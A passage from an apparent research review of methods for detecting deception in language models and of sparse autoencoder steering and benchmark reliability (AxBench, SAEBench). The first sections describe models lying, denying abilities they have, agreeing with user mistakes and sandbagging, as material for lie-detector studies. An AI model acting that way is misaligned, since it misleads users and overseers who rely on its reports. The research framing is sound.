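Deception probes may also detect answers that don't address the question. For example, a remark about antelope doesn't answer a question about hippopotamuses, even if the speaker doesn't mean to mislead. This would explain why Mistral's probe flagged more misleading answers than false ones. Adding irrelevant but harmless answers would test this explanation.

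Without dialogue, the probes also flagged about half of the misleading statements, even though these are supposed to be true and there is nobody to mislead when no question has been asked. Berger wrote all of these statements by hand, whereas many of the honest ones came from the same dataset as the training statements, so the probes may have flagged some of the misleading statements because their wording was unfamiliar. If so, the probes are even worse at detecting misleading statements than the table suggests.

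### Lies that the models produced themselves

Researchers often train lie detectors on text that someone else wrote and attributed to the model. These detectors might generalise badly because such text differs from the model's own lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this explanation with lies that open-weight models produced themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly before. In others, they denied abilities they had, agreed with a user's mistake, or gave a false account of how they had reached an answer.

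Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, rather than training activation probes. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. On the types used in training, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the AUC of the same model prompted without fine-tuning.

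This agrees with *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of honest and deceptive responses, which found that existing detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. Training on a model's own lies does not seem to solve the problem, at least for fine-tuned detectors.

The exceptions suggest what the detectors learned. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and training on other lies hardly helped with sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Gupta and colleagues suspect something similar of Apollo's probes.

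A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt alone, which makes it a strong baseline. But this score may overstate its accuracy, because another language model, GPT-5, labeled the same transcripts with some extra information, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

### Who decides that a response is deceptive

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses by simple rules, such as whether the model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them. Many of the changes were to labels for agreement with the user, because an unsure model may switch answers by chance. The review may also be unreliable. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 80% of factual lies and 70% of false explanations, but these rates are very uncertain because there were only ten examples of each.

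Some of these disagreements reflect different standards rather than mistakes, as with the disputed sentences in CoLA. Smith and colleagues describe a response from MASK in which an assistant at a church has to say whether the staff know about rodents in the building. It admits that they do, but invents a pest-control company and claims that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary. MASK checks the response against a single statement, that the staff know about the rodents, and labels it honest. A language model that judged the whole transcript labeled it a lie, and Smith and colleagues often preferred the model's labels to MASK's.

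Labels like this can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose two detectors disagree on 30 responses. In 20 of these, the model admits the main fact but invents details, and only detector B flags them. Of the other ten, A is right on four and B on six. A alone is then right on 24 responses and B alone on six by MASK's standard, but if the whole transcript is judged, A alone is right on four and B alone on 26. The difference is significant under McNemar's test in both cases, favoring A in the first and B in the second.

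Gupta and colleagues' tests have the same problem. Flagging sarcasm is an error if the probe is meant to detect an intention to mislead, but if it is meant to detect statements the model knows to be false, many of the flags on sarcasm and wrong answers are correct, and a probe that doesn't flag them is worse. Smith and colleagues discuss knowingly false statements as an easier target, partly because models produce them more readily, but it is still debatable whether a line in a story counts as false.

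Role-play also affects the results that seem to favour probes. Apollo's insider-trading test gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot, and Smith and colleagues question whether it is trying to deceive anyone or just playing the part. Chughtai worked on both papers, so he is partly criticising his own earlier evidence. In another experiment, a prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity even when told to stop role-playing, whereas the same request nearly always ended the roles in MASK. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

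*Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to base labels on what each model believes. It asks a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if the model always gives the same answer. It then adds a hint that favours another answer and samples up to 16 responses. If only some follow the hint, it labels those deceptive and the rest honest, and it drops questions that don't produce both kinds. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. Both kinds of response have the same prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart by recognising the topic. But the hint might persuade the model, and a response labelled deceptive would then be an honest mistake.

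Another test in the same study concerns political censorship. A language model rates each response's deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the test uses only those scoring above 90 or below 10. This makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes the responses on which two detectors are most likely to disagree.

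## AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) start with the name of a concept and have a language model write texts that contain it. Researchers who study deception instead collect a model's responses first and then decide which ones are deceptive. Starting from names makes it easy to produce enough labelled data to compare methods on hundreds of concepts, but it also makes the results depend on the names.

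The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to determine whether a text contains a given concept. In steering, it has to make a model include the concept in its answers, usually by changing the model's activations as it generates text. Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which a probe can't show.

### From a description to a test

The concept names come from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 names for each of four SAEs, covering two layers in each chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Some names are clear, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", but others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", would be hard to work into an answer.

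For each concept, the 72 positive training examples are answers written by GPT-4o mini that include the concept. The 72 negatives are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set has about 72 more texts, including hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini uses a related word in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might use "bank" to mean a business that lends money.

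With this design, a classifier could learn to distinguish GPT-4o mini's writing from Gemma's instead of detecting the concept. The hard negatives limit the problem, since GPT-4o mini wrote those too. Even so, a classifier that only counts words has an AUC of 0.91, and Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in generated text.

Difference-in-means is the simplest of the methods that learn from these examples. It subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones, and uses the result as the concept's direction $d$. To detect the concept, it takes the dot product of $d$ with each token's activation and pools the results over the text. To steer, it adds a multiple of $d$ to each activation at one layer:

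$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

The SAE needs no training examples. Each concept's name comes from the description of an SAE latent, so that latent is used to detect the concept and its direction is used to steer. If the steering strength $\alpha$ is too small, the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the answer becomes nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore try 14 strengths for each concept on five instructions and test the best one on five others.

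GPT-4o mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while 0, 2 and 2 give 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept's name or by ignoring it.

### Average results

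These are averages over the four layers. The win rates are for steering, with ties counting half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
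| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |

For detection, prompting means asking a language model to rate how strongly the concept is present. For steering, it means putting an instruction to include the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, before the user's instruction. Prompting steers best, and its lead grows with model size. It scores about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE stays below 0.2 on both. LoReFT, another fine-tuning method, comes second overall with 0.741.

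The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than the SAE. Training can give a probe any weights that help separate the two classes, including weights that cancel out irrelevant variation, so adding the probe's direction to an activation may not produce the concept.

### How often the SAE failed completely

Difference-in-means has a 45% higher average steering score than the SAE, but it wins on only 59% of concepts. The paper does not list the concepts on which the SAE did better, though someone could identify them by rerunning the comparison on the public datasets. Even without that list, the published averages and win rates are enough to work out roughly how the SAE's scores are distributed.

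An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, and a concept's score is the average over five answers, so it is either 0 or at least 0.2. One weak method, which trains a steering vector directly on the positive texts, averaged only 0.001 at layer 20 of the 2B model, so it must have scored 0 on more than 99% of the concepts. Its win rate against the SAE was still 32%. A tie counts as half a win, and the method could hardly ever have won outright, so nearly all of that 32% must come from concepts where both methods scored 0. The SAE therefore scored 0 on about 63% of the concepts. On the other 37% it averaged about 0.4, which is the score when two answers get 1 and three get 0. The same calculation for layer 31 of the 9B model gives a share of zeros between 59% and 68%.

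The SAE's low average therefore combines complete failure on most concepts with partial success on a minority, so many of its ties with weak baselines are cases where both methods failed. The SAE did at least as well as prompting on between 5.5% and 11% of concepts, depending on how many of those were ties.

In one of the paper's examples, models are asked to explain natural selection while expressing the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The model steered with the SAE partly succeeds. Its answer begins "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and goes on to praise the participants, as if reviewing an event. It scores 1.2, the same as a sample from ReFT-r1. The prompted model compares evolution to a sculptor at work and scores 1.5.

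### A working latent with the wrong description

Suppose a latent responds to texts about Italy but has the description "names of researchers and scientific authors", like one in the study of 113 datasets. AxBench would generate texts about researchers and check whether the latent is active on them. It would mostly be inactive, so its AUC would be close to 0.5. Steering with it would produce answers about Italy, and the judge would rate the described concept as absent. The latent would fail both tests even if it were perfect at detecting texts about Italy and steering answers towards Italy.

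This risk doesn't apply to the other methods. They learn the concept from texts that GPT-4o mini wrote to match the name, so they have something consistent to learn even when the name is meaningless.

The last two rows of the table show how much this matters for detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the latent with the highest AUC for each concept, the average rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching description. If correctly described latents had an AUC of 0.92 and all others 0.5, for example, an average of 0.695 would mean that 46% of the descriptions were right, though the real AUCs surely vary more than that. Some of the improvement may come from latents that respond to GPT-4o mini's style, and 0.917 is barely above the score of the classifier that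 counts words.

Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So either the SAEs are poor at steering, or a latent that detects a concept is often not the one that produces it. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' results are at least partly due to the automatic descriptions, which often refer to particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

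### Labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven forums, including cooking, law and physics, and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag.

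They count a latent as present in a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and choose the share that gives the best match with the tag. They measure the match with a calibrated F1 score. If the latent is present in a share $t$ of the posts with the tag and a share $f$ of the others, the score is

$$F_1^c = \frac{2t}{2t + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} f + (1-t)} .$$

This is the F1 score that the latent would have if a share $\pi_0$ of all posts had the tag, which makes common and rare tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces the score. A latent present in 50% of the tagged posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.40. One present in 90% of the tagged posts and 1% of the others scores only 0.15, although with $\pi_0 = 0.5$ it would score 0.94 and the first would score 0.67. They suspect that the low $\pi_0$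 works because users often leave out tags for minor topics, so a latent that responds to every passing mention seems to raise false alarms.

They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score. This score, which Arad and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how much amplifying a latent promotes the tokens associated with it. They test steering on the 50 best remaining latent-tag pairs from each forum.

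With these pairs, steering scores on several forums were about the same as AxBench's LoRA scores of 0.602 and 0.580 on the 9B model. The SAEs in AxBench scored 0.191 and 0.140 on that model. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked at layer 17, which they had held out.

Their ablations suggest that choosing better latents and renaming them both contributed. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, as did using SAEs with more active latents per token. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept, so how the strength was chosen probably doesn't explain the improvement.

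The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts. Tags like "baseball" are easier to write about than many Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting scored higher with these tags, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAE steering and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed, which easier labels alone would not explain. This is good evidence that the new labels fit the latents, but it doesn't show how LoRA or difference-in-means would do on the same tags.

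The tags also passed a filter that favours SAEs, because a tag enters the test only if some latent matches it well. Someone who wants to steer a model usually has a concept in mind already. The reply therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for most concepts people might choose.

The reply overturns the impression that SAE latents can hardly steer at all. Much of the SAEs' poor steering in AxBench came from the choice of latents and their descriptions. The rest of AxBench's conclusion stands, because prompting still steers better and the reply doesn't test detection against the baselines. The reply's title also overstates its results, which put SAEs roughly level with LoRA. Attempts to steer Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs didn't work well, so the positive result comes from one model.

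Some of the zeros in both studies may be the judge's mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent labelled "ornithology" and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge rated the concept 0. A latent labelled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, which was also rated 0. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one such error reduces it to 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

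### Interpretability scores and steering

People often choose SAEs for steering because their latents seem easy to understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict where a latent is active from a description of it. To measure steering, they averaged the AxBench steering scores of 100 latents from each SAE.

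To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau-b. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. If $A$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree, and $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied on each score, then

$$\tau_b = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{n_x n_y}} .$$

Like Spearman's coefficient, tau-b runs from −1 to 1. For three SAEs ranked A, B, C on interpretability and A, C, B on steering, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau-b is 0.33.

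Across all 90 SAEs, the tau-b between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this would mean that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. Some of the association may come from sparsity, which could affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average tau-b was 0.165 and its interval included zero. Tau-b was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

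Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the model's output. By default, their measure is the change in $-\log p$ when a latent is amplified, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the measure is −0.47. They ranked latents by the absolute size of this change, tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

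| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection roughly doubles the steering score, which agrees with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that the choice of latent matters a lot. The paper claims an improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over no selection. The scores in the table imply an improvement of about 30%. The output score also did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, once by 0.389 to 0.143. Keeping the subset that steers best may inflate the new measure's results if the same answers were used to choose the subset and to score it.

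After selection, tau-b between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the latents that steer best. The smaller subsets probably also give noisier averages, which would weaken any correlation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported −0.069, but it used the percentage gain from selection instead of the final steering score. That figure is weak evidence about final scores, because an SAE that starts low can gain a large percentage and still steer badly.

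These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a latent with an accurate description steers better than one without in the same SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that it may, since latents chosen only for their match with a tag steered well. A direct test would correlate the two scores across the individual latents of each SAE.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

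Like the study of 113 datasets, AxBench starts from named concepts. Its results are therefore also compatible with Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. If a concept is already known, researchers can label examples, train a probe or simply write a prompt. An SAE provides thousands of candidates for concepts that nobody had thought of, which none of these methods does.

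Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues (2025) of which concepts in a headline predict how many readers engage with it. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or selecting directly from the representations, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

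The AxBench results seem to count against this argument, because discovery relies on the same kind of automatic description that so often pointed to the wrong latent. Peng and colleagues answer that a discovered concept can be checked without the latent. If a description suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, people or a language model can label which headlines are about protests and test this directly. A wrong description then wastes some time but doesn't produce a false finding. This answer is convincing for the concepts an SAE proposes, but checking can't recover the ones it misses.

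The division between known and unknown concepts also comes from sorting published results, and those studies differ in their models, data and baselines. A fairer test would use the same concepts for discovery and detection. Researchers could assign invented click counts to a set of headlines, based on twenty concepts chosen without looking at any SAE's descriptions. An SAE, a topic model and a language model reading the headlines would each propose twenty explanations, and the researchers would record which of the concepts each method found and which only one method found. They would then reveal the concepts' names and have SAE latents, probes and prompts detect the same concepts in new headlines. If Peng and colleagues are right, the SAE should find more of the hidden concepts than the topic model or the language model, even if probes and prompts detect them better once they are named.

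## Scoring whole SAEs and single features

Wang and colleagues gave each of their 90 SAEs one interpretability score and one steering score. People who design SAEs rely on such scores to decide which changes to keep, and the changes are often small, such as a different sparsity penalty. A score can guide these decisions only if real improvements change it more than chance does. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

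Most groups use SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, audited the six SAEBench metrics meant to measure overall quality.

| Metric | Question | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurate is a probe on the best $k$ latents? | 5 datasets |
| sae-probes | The same | The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues |
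| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does removing a few latents correct a biased probe? | 2 datasets |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing a few latents harm one probe and spare related ones? | 2 datasets |
| Autointerp | Do descriptions of latents predict where they are active? | 1,000 latents |
| RAVEL | Can latents change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and leave others alone? | Facts about cities and other entities |

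### Removing latents from a probe

SCR starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose that all the doctors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women. A probe for profession can then succeed by detecting gender. The test finds the $N$ latents whose average values differ most between texts about men and texts about women, and sets them to zero. It then measures the probe's accuracy on balanced texts, in which gender and profession are unrelated:

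$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced texts. If the biased probe is 62% accurate before the removal and 77% after it, and the fair probe is 92% accurate, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses four professions with one probe each. For the nurse probe, the test finds the $N$ latents whose removal lowers its accuracy most, and checks what the same removal does to the other three probes. Write $\Delta_{c \to c'}$ for the drop in probe $c'$ when the latents for profession $c$ are gone. Then

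$$\mathrm{TPP} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\Big[\Delta_{c\to c} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c'\neq c}\Delta_{c\to c'}\Big].$$

If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, nurses contribute 0.18.

Both ideas are sensible, but both tests remove a fixed number of latents, 10 by default. Imagine an SAE with one perfect latent for gender. Removing it alone might raise the biased probe's accuracy from 62% to 90%, a score of 0.93. But the test also removes nine others that merely correlate with gender. If some of them help the probe recognise nurses, accuracy may fall back to 80% and the score to 0.60. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents wouldn't lose accuracy this way. This is only a possible explanation, since Chanin doesn't establish why SCR fails, but the problem should get worse as $N$ grows.

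TPP has a different problem when $N$ is small. On a public Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, removing ten latents gives a score of only 0.025, presumably because other latents carry much of the same information. Removing 500 gives 0.345. But a smaller SAE from the same collection has only about 125 active latents per token, so a test that removes 500 can hardly show that a few latents isolate a concept.

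### Rescoring one SAE with new seeds

Chanin ran every test five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise from the test. The SAE has 65,000 latents and comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Coefficient of variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
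|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

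The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the seeds are independent, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. With a known $\sigma$, a difference would be significant at the 5% level above $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$. But here an estimate $s$ from only five runs has to stand in for $\sigma$, so the multiplier 1.96 gives way to 2.776, the corresponding value of the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

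$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

For TPP with $N=50$, the threshold is 0.083, so a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the first. With the default $N=10$, the coefficient of variation is 39% and the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the score.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, it is $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom, or about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its own formula and would lead readers to mistake some noise for progress. Running both SAEs with the same seeds might lower the threshold further, for the same reason that shared test items do, but the audit didn't include this test.

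The newer version of sparse probing is less noisy partly because it averages over more datasets. An error of 0.05 on one dataset moves the mean by 0.01 when there are 5 datasets, but by only 0.0004 when there are 113. If the errors were independent and equal in size, going from 5 datasets to 113 would divide the noise by $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The measured reduction was about ninefold for $k=1$ and less than twofold for $k=5$, though rounding makes both ratios rough. The newer version also tunes its L1 penalty by cross-validation, and Chanin didn't test the two changes separately. Having 113 datasets also makes it possible to compare two SAEs dataset by dataset, which 5 are too few to support, but it doesn't remove faults that many datasets share, such as labels that can be predicted from a text's length.

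### True features in synthetic data

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 features with known directions. Some features are common and others rare, and two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, enough to represent roughly the 4,096 most common features.

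One measure of true quality pairs each decoder direction $d_i$ with a different true direction $g_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(d_i,\, g_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

A second measure checks whether latents are active at the right times. The table shows Spearman correlations between the first measure and benchmark scores across the 35 SAEs.

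| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing ($k=1$, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP ($N=10$, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR ($N=10$, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row is for concepts that combine a common feature with a rare one, on the assumption that human concepts seldom match single features. Sparse probing does well here, but it separates bad SAEs from decent ones more easily than decent ones from good ones, because its scores level off near the maximum. On single common features with $k=16$, nearly every SAE is more than 99% accurate, although their true quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

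The default TPP score is unrelated to true quality. When the test uses rare features that the SAEs had no room for, the correlation rises to 0.42, although there should be none.

SCR with $N=10$ ranks a perfect SAE, whose directions and latent values are exactly the true ones, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The metric looks acceptable when only the trained SAEs are compared. With $N=500$, better SAEs tend to score lower, as one would expect if most of the removals cause unintended damage.

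These results depend somewhat on the artificial data. On three variants of the generator, TPP correlated with true quality at 0.65 to 0.77. But each set contained only nine SAEs, including one perfect and three deliberately broken ones, which makes a positive correlation easy to get. SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the data, but some of these values come from only five SAEs, so a few swapped ranks can change the correlation a lot. TPP's noise is a stronger reason to avoid it than its failure on one synthetic model.

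### Scores during training

A useful score should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and scored them at 28 points during training. Sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentangle score rose for all four. TPP fell for all four when $N$ was 50 or more. SCR fell even at its default setting for the two SAEs of the simpler design, BatchTopK, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger drop totals about 0.09 over the period measured, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference. More training may not improve features in every respect, but it would be odd for an SAE to get worse at isolating concepts while most other scores improved.

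Those four SAEs differ a lot. Researchers more often compare close relatives, so Chanin also trained four variants of one design, Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes at once. The variants differ only in how many dictionary sizes each training step uses. With three training seeds per variant and nine scores from each run, Chanin split the variance of each metric into three parts and computed

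$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}} .$$

Here $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds of one variant, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance within one run. Fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise gave a share above 20%. Only seven of 34 metrics exceeded 20%. Four of them measure reconstruction error or the share of latents that are ever active, which any training log already contains. The other three are sae-probes with $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL's disentangle score.

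The count of 34 treats every setting as a separate metric, so SCR and TPP account for 14 of them. The four variants may also be about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric wouldn't separate them. For nine metrics, each training seed produced a different winner, but random winners would do that for about 13 of the 34. The experiment does show that a single run can't settle a choice like this. Even the dependable metrics give different winners. Using one dictionary size per step gives the best reconstruction error with every seed, while using two always gives the best score on sae-probes with $k=5$.

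### Writing and scoring an explanation

Autointerp is the only one of the six metrics that scores each latent separately and then averages the scores. One language model, the explainer, describes the latent, and a second, the scorer, predicts from that description alone where the latent is active.

In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and judges from the latent's description whether each one activates it, answering yes or no. Suppose the description is "mentions of living rooms", and the scorer says yes to nine of ten activating texts and two of ten non-activating texts. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the success rates on the two groups, here $(0.9+0.8)/2 = 0.85$. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the latent is active on exactly those tokens. A description such as "texts about homes" could do well on detection but badly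 on fuzzing, because it doesn't identify which words activate the latent.

The negative texts in detection are usually random, and few random texts mention homes of any kind, so the vague description may score as high as the precise one.

### Stable averages and unstable latents

How much does a latent's score depend on the latent, and how much on the procedure? To find out, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied one part of the procedure at a time for about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

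- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten of the 100 most strongly activating texts the explainer reads (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (three paraphrases of each description)

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Besides detection and fuzzing, the evaluation used simulation, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates, and purity, which measures how far strong activation is limited to texts that express the described concept.

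Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
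|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, the wording of a description hardly matters, and the draw matters much more. For all metrics except fuzzing, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random lists would, or less. The top-ten lists also failed to match between the Pile and C4. Differences in content can explain low agreement between some corpora, since a latent for Python syntax should do badly on Wikipedia, but the Pile and C4 are both general web text.

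Almost none of this is visible in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, while the mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705.

Part of the instability probably comes from small samples. A detection score based on 20 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of about 0.1 if the true value is 0.7, so repeated scores could easily range from 0.5 to 0.9. If most latents have similar true scores, noise of that size is enough to change their ranking substantially. Scoring each latent on more texts would reduce the noise.

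Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the total variance comes from each source, including the SAE's architecture. On Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and architecture for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounts for 67% on Pythia and 62% on Apertus. Architecture's largest share is 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 50%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, as with Natarajan and colleagues' instruction pairs, and one of the four corpora is computer code.

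The paper concludes that published comparisons of SAE architectures may reflect differences in procedure. This is convincing for two papers that use different corpora or explainers, but less so for two SAEs that one group scores in the same way. As written, the paper's model for the shares treats the draw as shifting all latents together. A 59% share would then make the averages jump from draw to draw, which conflicts with the paper's account of stable means. The share probably also includes changes specific to each latent, which largely cancel in an average. In Chanin's audit, the mean over 1,000 latents varied by only 0.004 between seeds.

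The largest difference between architectures in the study was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores on Pythia. With 250 latents per SAE, that would be almost five standard errors. But the same two architectures scored almost the same on fuzzing, so whether one looks better than the other depends on the metric.

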